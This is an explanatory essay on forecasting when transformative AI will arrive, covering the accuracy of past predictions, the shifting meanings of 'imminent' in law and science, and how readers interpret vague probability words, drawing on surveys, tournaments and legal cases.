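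Most proposed pauses are too short to explain a date after 2040. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and companies then pause for three years, her date moves to 2031. A pause would have to last more than a decade and cover every country with a leading developer to move her date into the 2040s. If she gives such a pause a 20% chance, that puts up to 20% of her probability after 2040 but leaves her median in the next few years. Research might also continue during a pause, making progress faster than usual once the pause ended.

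### Adding the obstacles together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 entry to an Open Philanthropy contest, combines these obstacles into a single estimate. It lists the steps in software, hardware and politics that must happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It then estimates the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones succeed, and multiplies the results.

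Multiplying the chances of many steps can turn moderate doubts about each one into a very low overall probability. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give 0.6% overall, while ten at 90% give 35%, so the result is very sensitive to the estimate for each step.

One reader objected to the 60% that the entry gave to an early step on algorithms. The estimate seemed to reflect all the ways complicated projects go wrong, but later steps counted some of the same failures again. Success at one step should also greatly raise the chances of the next. For example, AI that can do the work of the best engineers can also help to design chips and robots. Anyone who estimates the later chances without fully imagining a world with such AI will set them too low.

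Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will then transform the world within a short time. Each claim covers both what will happen and how soon. A person can agree about what will happen in all three cases and still put the transformation in the 2050s by expecting several years of delay at each stage.

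### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues that nobody should try to settle these disputes before making plans, and in "Broad Timelines" he recommends a distribution wide enough to include both the early and the late dates. His first reason is that well-informed people have disagreed for years. Anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree see things more clearly, but among equals they should do so about half the time. His second reason is that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. His own forecast, from early 2026, is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

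Murphy and colleagues' data support both his reasons. Across all LEAP questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The first reason weakens when new evidence arrives, because forecasters who have examined it are better informed than those who have not. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress came out months after Ord's essay and gave some forecasters a reason to move closer to the early dates. But it did little to settle whether hard-to-check work or slow adoption would hold back everything else, so forecasters still have good reason to leave some probability on much later dates.

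Ord thinks governments commonly make two mistakes when dates are uncertain. They may choose whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much.

Acting on the whole distribution means preparing for early arrival while continuing some work that takes years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord's example is a book that needs five years to have much influence. He gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate effects. For someone who puts the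 chance at 60%, the book would have to do more than 2.5 times as much good. Long projects should also allow for changes in the world, since by 2035 the leading companies may be different and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own.

One reader of the essay agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because fewer people are working on that case, its risks are greater, and the near future is easier to plan for. He added that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. Ord agrees that early dates deserve extra weight, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk give them too much.

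Another reader thought the opposite about the same people. Much of their research on problems other than controlling AI assumes there will be decades to use the results, and few of them work on slowing AI down, which would help most if transformative AI is coming soon.

A third objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI could arrive years apart, since AI might double the rate of technological progress long before it made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord accepted this, but said that a precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, would lead forecasters to spend their effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep doing for legal or personal reasons. Forecasters would also still have to work out how that date related to the deadline for making AI safe.

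## How well have past forecasts held up?

The best-known early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were decades too early. In the past few years, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1985 no machine was close to this. In 1950 Alan Turing had made a more modest prediction, that by about 2000 a computer could pass for a person roughly 30% of the time in a short typed conversation.

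Predictions like Simon's may not be typical, because people retell the ones that failed badly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They took 95 dated predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, an AI research group. They reduced each to a single year for human-level AI and tested two popular theories about the predictions.

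Past predictions give little support to the theory that people expect AI to arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes an edited version of the same collection, reports almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

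The other theory is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to be exciting but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. This theory did better, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. But sound reasoning can also produce a constant distance. If arrival times follow the simple curve that fits the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median stays 24 years away for as long as HLMI has not arrived.

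Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. The column Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

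Armstrong and Sotala also inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws as the 15 that had already failed, because the failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the full collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that only short forecasts have had time to fail. Suppose that in 1990 three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 50 years. By 2012 the first two predictions would have failed, but the third could still have been right. Any list of failures will therefore contain too many short forecasts, however good or bad the forecasters were.

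The earliest public predictions seem to have been unusually optimistic. All six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. But people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so publicly. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. That figure is rough, because his form seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that few of them shared Simon's optimism.

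### Forecasts that were too slow

AI researchers' forecasts for narrow tasks did well at first. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace of progress "just right". AI had not yet reached the milestones for laundry folding and the video game Angry Birds.

Forecasts from 2022 have done worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions from the tournament in which superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability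 of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, so the participants were not sceptical about technology in general.

Todd's October 2026 review covers newer forecasts, many of them from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most panelists about the two benchmarks in the first rows of this table, and AI still easily exceeded his forecasts.

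| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, all by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
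| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, and all three groups surveyed expected it to at least double by December. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a measurement showing that it had already doubled.

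Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. At the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to about 40% in a year, which is a little over four doublings.

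The largest miss was on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers put the date at about 2054. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat, researchers had put it 27 years away, in about 2050. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts had done somewhat better. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that these experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

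Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that steady work is much easier to forecast than new insight, citing famous mathematical conjectures as an example. An unpredictable insight may also come decades early, although people often use this argument to defend late dates for AGI.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expected rapid progress made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had worked in AI for only a few years or not at all, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

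| Question for the end of 2025 | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
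| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion.

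In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and judged that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 12 months after publication would happen after 16 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Its largest error was to overestimate public concern about AI, as Epoch AI's respondents also did. It also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. So far, only the scenario's opening, before AI takes over AI research, can be compared with events.

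### Forecasts that were too fast

Some AI company leaders expected even faster progress than this. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven famous predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and four of those had missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The anonymous site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its score of one in five does not measure how reliable leaders are in general.

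The other two misses are less clear-cut. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen in that time, but by November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic itself. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That counts heavily against his advice but less against his forecast of what the software could do, since hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads scans better.

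Todd's impression is that the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He thinks that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

A researcher at Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and to a lesser extent economic indicators.

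### How the medians have moved

Forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier since the late 2010s, but not steadily, and some dates moved later for years at a time.

| Forecast | Median, with the year of the forecast in brackets |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers, full automation of labour | 2136 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| AI researchers, major open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023), 2054 (2024) |
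| Cotra, TAI | 2050 (2020), 2040 (2022) |
| Metaculus users, AGI | about 2070 (2020), 2030 (February 2025), 2033 (February 2026), 2030 (July 2026) |

Kokotajlo's median for AGI also moved later and then earlier. It went from about 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 to about 2030 by January 2026, then moved earlier again, most sharply after METR's study of Anthropic in November. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 15% of the LEAP panelists who answered twice raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by more than one level on the Technological Richter Scale, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

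If forecasters use their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict whether they will next raise or lower their probability of an event such as AGI by 2040. A forecaster who expects to raise it next year already has a reason to raise it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters reacted too little to new evidence each time. The researchers' date for HLMI may be an example, since it barely moved in six years and then came forward by thirteen years. The movements on Metaculus since early 2025 look more like ordinary responses to mixed news.

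### What short-range errors show about 2040 and 2070

Benchmark scores have risen faster than most people expected, but AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters predicted this limited effect, including some who expect transformative AI early, so it doesn't show whether the early or late forecasts are right. Todd, for example, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but also wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

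Neither side has been clearly more accurate on short-range questions either. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100. That result concerns risks, not arrival dates, but it is a reason not to choose long-range forecasters by their short-range scores.

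One reason is that forecasters disagree about what a benchmark score implies. Suppose two people each give AGI a 30% chance by 2040, and AI then does far better on a test than either expected. The first thinks the result is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it is not, so her odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%. The second thinks AGI depends mainly on robots and on learning from experience, which the test does not measure, so he stays at 30%. Epoch AI describes a similar disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, who differ less over how fast scores will rise than over how much they matter.

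The missed date for mathematics is stronger evidence because it was a forecast about the 2050s, not about next year. It shows that AI researchers can be decades too late about a hard intellectual task, but not that they usually are. An event can prove a forecast for 2054 too late at any time, but nobody can find out that it was too early until 2054 has passed. For now, any list of failed forecasts about the 2050s will therefore contain only forecasts that were too late, a bias that mirrors the one in the list of failed early predictions.

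Revenue may give an earlier test of AI's economic effect. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output, so their revenue could beat every forecast without visibly changing GDP. If it kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would reach about $11 trillion by mid-2029, roughly a tenth of today's world output. So within about three years, either that growth will slow sharply or AI's effects will be plain in the economic statistics.

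The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

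## What does the word imminent mean?

People can check a forecast that gives a date and a percentage, but many warnings give only a word such as "imminent". An imminent event is about to happen, and is usually one that people fear. How near it must be depends on what the speaker wants to justify, and governments have argued about that since the 1840s.

### Origin and neighbouring words

Merriam-Webster's *Imminent* traces the word to the Latin *imminere*, to "project so as to overhang", which could also mean to threaten. An overhanging rock may fall today or stay up for a thousand years, so the original image implies danger but no date. English writers were using the word for danger by the fifteenth century. The Middle English Dictionary's *iminent* entry includes a Dublin order of 1466 requiring the Augustinian friars to block a road because of "perayles that ben imynent of horsemen". Wiktionary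 notes that people use the word for danger, threat and death, although a merger or a birth can be imminent too.

"Soon" can describe a longer wait than "imminent" and doesn't imply a threat. A couple who plan to move house in six months can say they are moving soon, but few people would call the move imminent until they had started packing. Planners use "near-term" for the earliest of several periods, and the length of that period depends on the subject. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the near term runs from 2021 to 2040.

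"Inevitable" means certain to happen, whether soon or much later. Wiktionary lists it as a synonym of "imminent", but the death of a healthy twenty-year-old is inevitable without being imminent. An imminent event may also still not happen. A storm a few hours from the coast, for example, might change course at the last moment, according to the learner's dictionary WordUp.

In everyday use, an imminent event must be likely, not just possible at any time. Lightning could strike a particular house tonight, but we wouldn't call the strike imminent, because it almost certainly won't happen. "Imminent" has a weaker meaning in one religious use. Many evangelical Christians call the return of Christ imminent because they believe that nothing else has to happen first. They think it could come today, but they need not expect it in their lifetimes.

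### Three things the word can convey

Suppose a dam is cracking, engineers expect it to burst tonight, and it takes four hours to evacuate the valley below. Someone who warns that a flood is imminent could be telling people any of three things:

- little time is left before the flood;
- the process that will cause it is already under way;
- this is the last chance to respond, because anyone who waits will have too little time.

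All three are true at the dam, so nobody needs to ask which one the speaker meant. In other cases, one can be true without the others. On the day before an election, little time is left, but nobody has started voting. Melting ice is already raising the sea, but the water may take centuries to flood a particular city. A pension fund may have to raise contributions this year to avoid running out of money in thirty years.

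Courts and governments have had to choose between these meanings, because the choice can determine whether a state may attack another or whether a speaker goes to prison.

### Self-defence

In December 1837 a force from British-ruled Canada crossed into the United States, set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels, and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain said it had acted in self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

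Webster's phrase does not include the word "imminent", but it became the standard test of whether an attack is imminent enough for a state to strike first. The test requires that the state have little time left and no other way to respond, such as negotiating. The Nuremberg Tribunal used Webster's words after the Second World War when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

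Lawyers also needed evidence that an attack was coming. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, says this was usually a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. The Bush administration argued that terrorists and hostile states with hidden weapons would give no such sign, so the United States "must adapt the concept of imminent threat". It was prepared to act even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain, and thought the case for acting grew with the size of the threat. By that reasoning, a terrible enough attack could justify force even if it was unlikely or years away.

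The Department of Justice's draft white paper *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011) loosened the requirement further. It set out conditions under which the government could lawfully kill an American abroad who was a senior leader of al-Qa'ida. One condition was that he posed an imminent threat of violent attack, but the department did not require clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future. It argued that officials should consider the "window of opportunity" for stopping the plotters, who might disappear if officials had to wait until the preparations were complete.

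For example, officials might locate a plotter today, expect his attack in six months, and doubt that they will ever find him again. Little of the attack may be under way, but today may be their last chance to prevent it. The department's reading lets officials treat the threat as imminent, but Webster's test probably would not, because they have six months to deliberate.

The department also reasoned that al-Qa'ida's leaders were always plotting. If a leader had recently been involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there was no evidence that he had given them up, officials could conclude that he still posed one. By this reasoning, a threat can stay "imminent" for years without an attack. Dixon Osburn of Human Rights First, an advocacy group, objected that the concept "appears to require neither imminence nor a specific threat". This is hard to answer as a point about language,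 because the department had given a reason for acting quickly rather than a reason to think that an attack was near.

The argument returned in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that within a year or a year and a half Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop its nuclear programme. His claim concerned the last chance to act and did not imply that Iran was about to attack. Saletan (2026), in *No, There Was No ‘Imminent Threat’ From Iran*, listed it among twelve ways officials and their allies had stretched the word "imminent". He concluded that "the opportunity, not the threat" was imminent.

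Rubio also argued that Israel was about to strike Iran and that Iran would immediately retaliate against American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that this prediction depends on two uncertain events instead of one. If Israel had an 80% chance of attacking and Iran then had an 80% chance of retaliating against Americans, the chance of both would be 64%. The more serious objection is that the United States had helped plan Israel's attack and could have removed the threat of retaliation by calling off the attack, so this was not its last chance to avoid being hit.

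Defenders of the war replied that a strict test leaves no time for defence. The Washington Examiner's *Iran — whose decision is it?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that it is already too late when an enemy is loading a nuclear warhead at the launch site. That is a good reason not to wait until the final minutes, but it does not establish how many months or years earlier a state may strike. Feith (2026), a former Pentagon official, preferred to drop the requirement of imminence, which at least leaves the word with its ordinary meaning. He wrote that insisting on it would "consign international law to irrelevance". The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) instead described the attack as the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict. The journalists Lewis and Zengerle reported that more than 100 specialists in international law disagreed with the government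 and found no evidence of an imminent threat that could justify self-defence.

### Incitement

American courts faced a similar choice over speech that might lead to violence. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis thought the government could punish a speaker for the danger of their speech only if the harm might come before there was an opportunity for full discussion. This is the last-chance meaning of "imminent", with public debate as the response.

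The Supreme Court adopted a different test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally of possible "revengeance". Under that test, a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is also likely to produce it. Nearness and likelihood are separate requirements. A state can't punish a speech that is sure to cause a riot next year, because the riot is too far away, or a call to riot this minute that the crowd ignores, because a riot is unlikely.

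*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how soon the action has to be. As police cleared an antiwar demonstration from a street, Gregory Hess said the protesters would take the street "later", or possibly "again". The Court overturned his conviction for disorderly conduct, partly because he had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time". "Later" was not soon enough, although the Court did not specify a number of minutes or hours. A strict reading is easier to accept here than in self-defence, because police who wait for a riot to come closer can usually still prevent it, whereas a state that waits for a missile launch may not be able to stop the missile.

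### Dangerous workplaces

US workplace-safety law provides a practical test for the last-chance meaning of "imminent". The section reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* lets a federal court order an employer to remove a danger or keep workers away from it. The danger must be one that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately or before ordinary enforcement procedures could eliminate it.

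Suppose an inspector expects a scaffold to collapse in about two months. The danger is imminent, and the inspector can recommend going to court, if the ordinary procedures would take six months, but not if they would take two weeks, even though the scaffold is in the same condition. The definition has no fixed time limit, but anyone who knows how long enforcement takes can work one out. This makes the definition much easier to check than the Department of Justice's "window of opportunity", which depends on whether officials think they will get another chance.

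### Warnings with a stated time span

Some scientists and doctors specify a time period when they use the word. The Philippine volcano agency, PHIVOLCS, uses level 4 of its alert scale, one below the top, to mean that a hazardous eruption is imminent. When it raised Taal volcano to that level on 12 January 2020, it said that a hazardous explosive eruption was possible within hours to days. Taal was already throwing out ash, but the larger eruption did not follow, and two weeks later the agency lowered the alert. That did not make the warning false, because the agency had called the eruption only "possible" and had not given a probability.

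Doctors who treat osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, use "imminent" for a much longer period. By "imminent fracture risk" they usually mean a high risk of breaking a bone within the next one or two years, which is short compared with the ten years over which they often estimate fracture risk. A volcanologist who described an eruption two years away as imminent would mislead people nearby.

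### Three hard cases

Whether these events count as imminent depends on which of the three meanings is used: an asteroid that will certainly hit the Earth in 40 years unless someone deflects it, an earthquake with a 1% chance of happening each year, and a flood due in ten years when the defences against it take fifteen years to build.

| Case | Is little time left? | Is the process under way? | Is this the last chance to respond? |
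|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | Yes | Not yet, if a mission can still wait |
| Earthquake | Probably not | Yes, if strain on the fault counts | No, there is no known deadline |
| Flood | Not in the everyday sense | Depends on the cause | Too late for full defences, but not for other measures |

The asteroid is on a collision course, so the process is under way, but that was also true centuries before anyone noticed. The last chance to respond depends on how hard a spacecraft can push. If we ignore the details of the asteroid's orbit, a push that changes its speed by 2 centimetres per second moves it about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the Earth's radius. If nobody can push harder than that, the spacecraft must arrive at least ten years before the impact. If the mission also takes ten years to build and fly, the last chance to respond comes twenty years before the impact.

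The earthquake could happen at any time, but with a steady 1% chance each year, the chance that it happens within ten years is only about 10%, and within 69 years it is 50%. Strain may have been building on the fault for centuries, so knowing that the process is "already under way" tells us little about when the earthquake will come. There is still good reason to start strengthening buildings. If the work takes twenty years, there is an 18% chance that the earthquake comes before it is finished, and starting a year later raises that to 19%. But no particular year is the last chance to start. The earthquake becomes imminent in the everyday sense when instruments detect that the fault has begun to slip, seconds before the shaking reaches a city.

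The flood is the hardest case. Ten years is a long time by everyday standards, but it is already too late to build full defences before the flood, because builders would have had to start five years ago. Other responses have later deadlines. If moving everyone out of the valley takes eight years, for instance, the town has two years left to start.

In the last-chance meaning, whether a flood is imminent depends partly on how quickly people can build. If a faster method let engineers finish the defences in four years, the town could wait up to six years before starting, even though the flood would come on the same day. "Urgent" is a clearer word for this meaning, because it describes the need to act without implying when the flood will come.

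## How do readers turn vague words into dates and probabilities?

A writer and a reader can understand a vague word quite differently without either noticing, unless one of them asks for a number. Psychologists have tested this many times with probability words such as "likely" and "possible", but the best-known case is a 1951 conversation between two American officials.

### "A serious possibility"

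In March 1951, US intelligence officials issued an estimate concluding that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered that he personally put the odds of an attack at about 65 to 35 in favour. The policy planning head was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

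Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him. The lowest odds anyone gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20, though they had all believed they agreed. It was their office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the same kind of disagreement had gone unnoticed in the earlier ones.

The estimate gave a year, so the officials disagreed only about how likely the attack was. If it had described the attack as "imminent" instead, they could also have disagreed about the date.

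Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary with a chart. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. Each phrase covered a range. "Probable" ran from 63% to 87%, which included Kent's own estimate for Yugoslavia. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility".

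Kent soon gave up trying to make the chart standard. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words, and Kent found this hard to answer.

A CIA survey of analysts and policy officials found a similar spread in the odds they took such expressions to imply. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, close to what Kent had meant. But only about half of each group answered within ten points of its most common answer. For "could" and "might", the most common answer in both groups was 50%.

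### How far people disagree

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, developed a way to measure what a phrase means to one person. They showed people two spinners with different probabilities and asked which one a phrase described better, and by how much. They used the answers to give each probability a membership value, from 0 if the phrase did not fit it at all to 1 if it fitted perfectly.

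Suppose that for one reader "possible" has a membership value of 0.5 at 10%, 1 at 30%, 1 at 50%, 0.5 at 70% and 0 at 90%. One way to reduce this to a single number is to weight each probability by its membership value:

(0.5 × 10% + 1 × 30% + 1 × 50% + 0.5 × 70%) ÷ 3 = 40%.

If pressed for a figure, a reader might say "possible" means 40%, but she would accept the word for anything from 10% to 70%.

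*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that a typical person accepts "almost certain" for a range of probabilities about 10 percentage points wide, and "possible" for a range more than 50 points wide. People also differ in how they interpret the same word. For about two thirds of participants in one study, "unlikely" fitted some low probability best and fitted less well on either side of it. For a quarter, it fitted better the closer the probability came to zero. A reader in the second group would find "unlikely" an excellent description of a 1% risk, while one in the first might find it too weak.

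Speakers' word choices vary as much as readers' interpretations. In another experiment, 20 people described 11 spinners in their own words and used 111 different phrases.

How readers interpret a vague word also depends on the event it describes. US weather forecasters could use "chance" in a rain forecast only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%, so they had more practice than most people with a fixed definition. When Wallsten and his colleagues asked forecasters what the word meant in medical statements, their average answer was 39% for a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained and 18% for a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot. The forecasters seem to have combined the word with their own knowledge of how common each event was, rather than relying on their professional definition.

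If readers do the same with AI, "a good chance of transformative AI this decade" will suggest a lower probability to someone who thinks industrial revolutions are very rare than to someone who has watched AI models improve every few months. The seriousness of the event may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. One study of medical scenarios found that people assigned higher probabilities to the same phrase when the consequences were worse. Another found that cancer patients interpreted such phrases similarly whether the side effect was illness or death.

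In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, because words were easier and more natural, but 70% preferred to receive other people's estimates as numbers, because numbers were more precise. About a third held both preferences.

### Printing numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standard vocabulary much like the one Kent wanted. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and a table gives the ranges for the other phrases. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the phrases as the IPCC intended.

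The researchers recruited 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, who read 13 sentences adapted from an IPCC report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups saw a range of numbers next to the probability phrase in every sentence.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
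|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, readers interpreted the extreme phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Across the four phrases, 53% of the estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. Printing the numbers in the sentence reduced that to 41%.

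The separate table helped only a little. When participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that "very likely" could mean, 6% of those with access to the table stayed within the IPCC's range, compared with 3% of those without it. An author who defines "imminent" once in a footnote should therefore not expect most readers to apply the definition.

The figure for "very unlikely" probably exaggerates the problem. To get enough sentences with negative phrases, the researchers rewrote some, so participants had to work out what it meant for heat waves to be "very unlikely" to "not continue" becoming more frequent. A reader who lost track of the two negatives could easily have given a high number.

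Budescu and his colleagues repeated the experiment with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern in every sample. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that about 19% of readers understood "very likely" as the IPCC intended when they had only the table, and about 37% did when the sentence itself included "greater than 90%". According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the great majority took "very likely" to mean a probability of about 70%.

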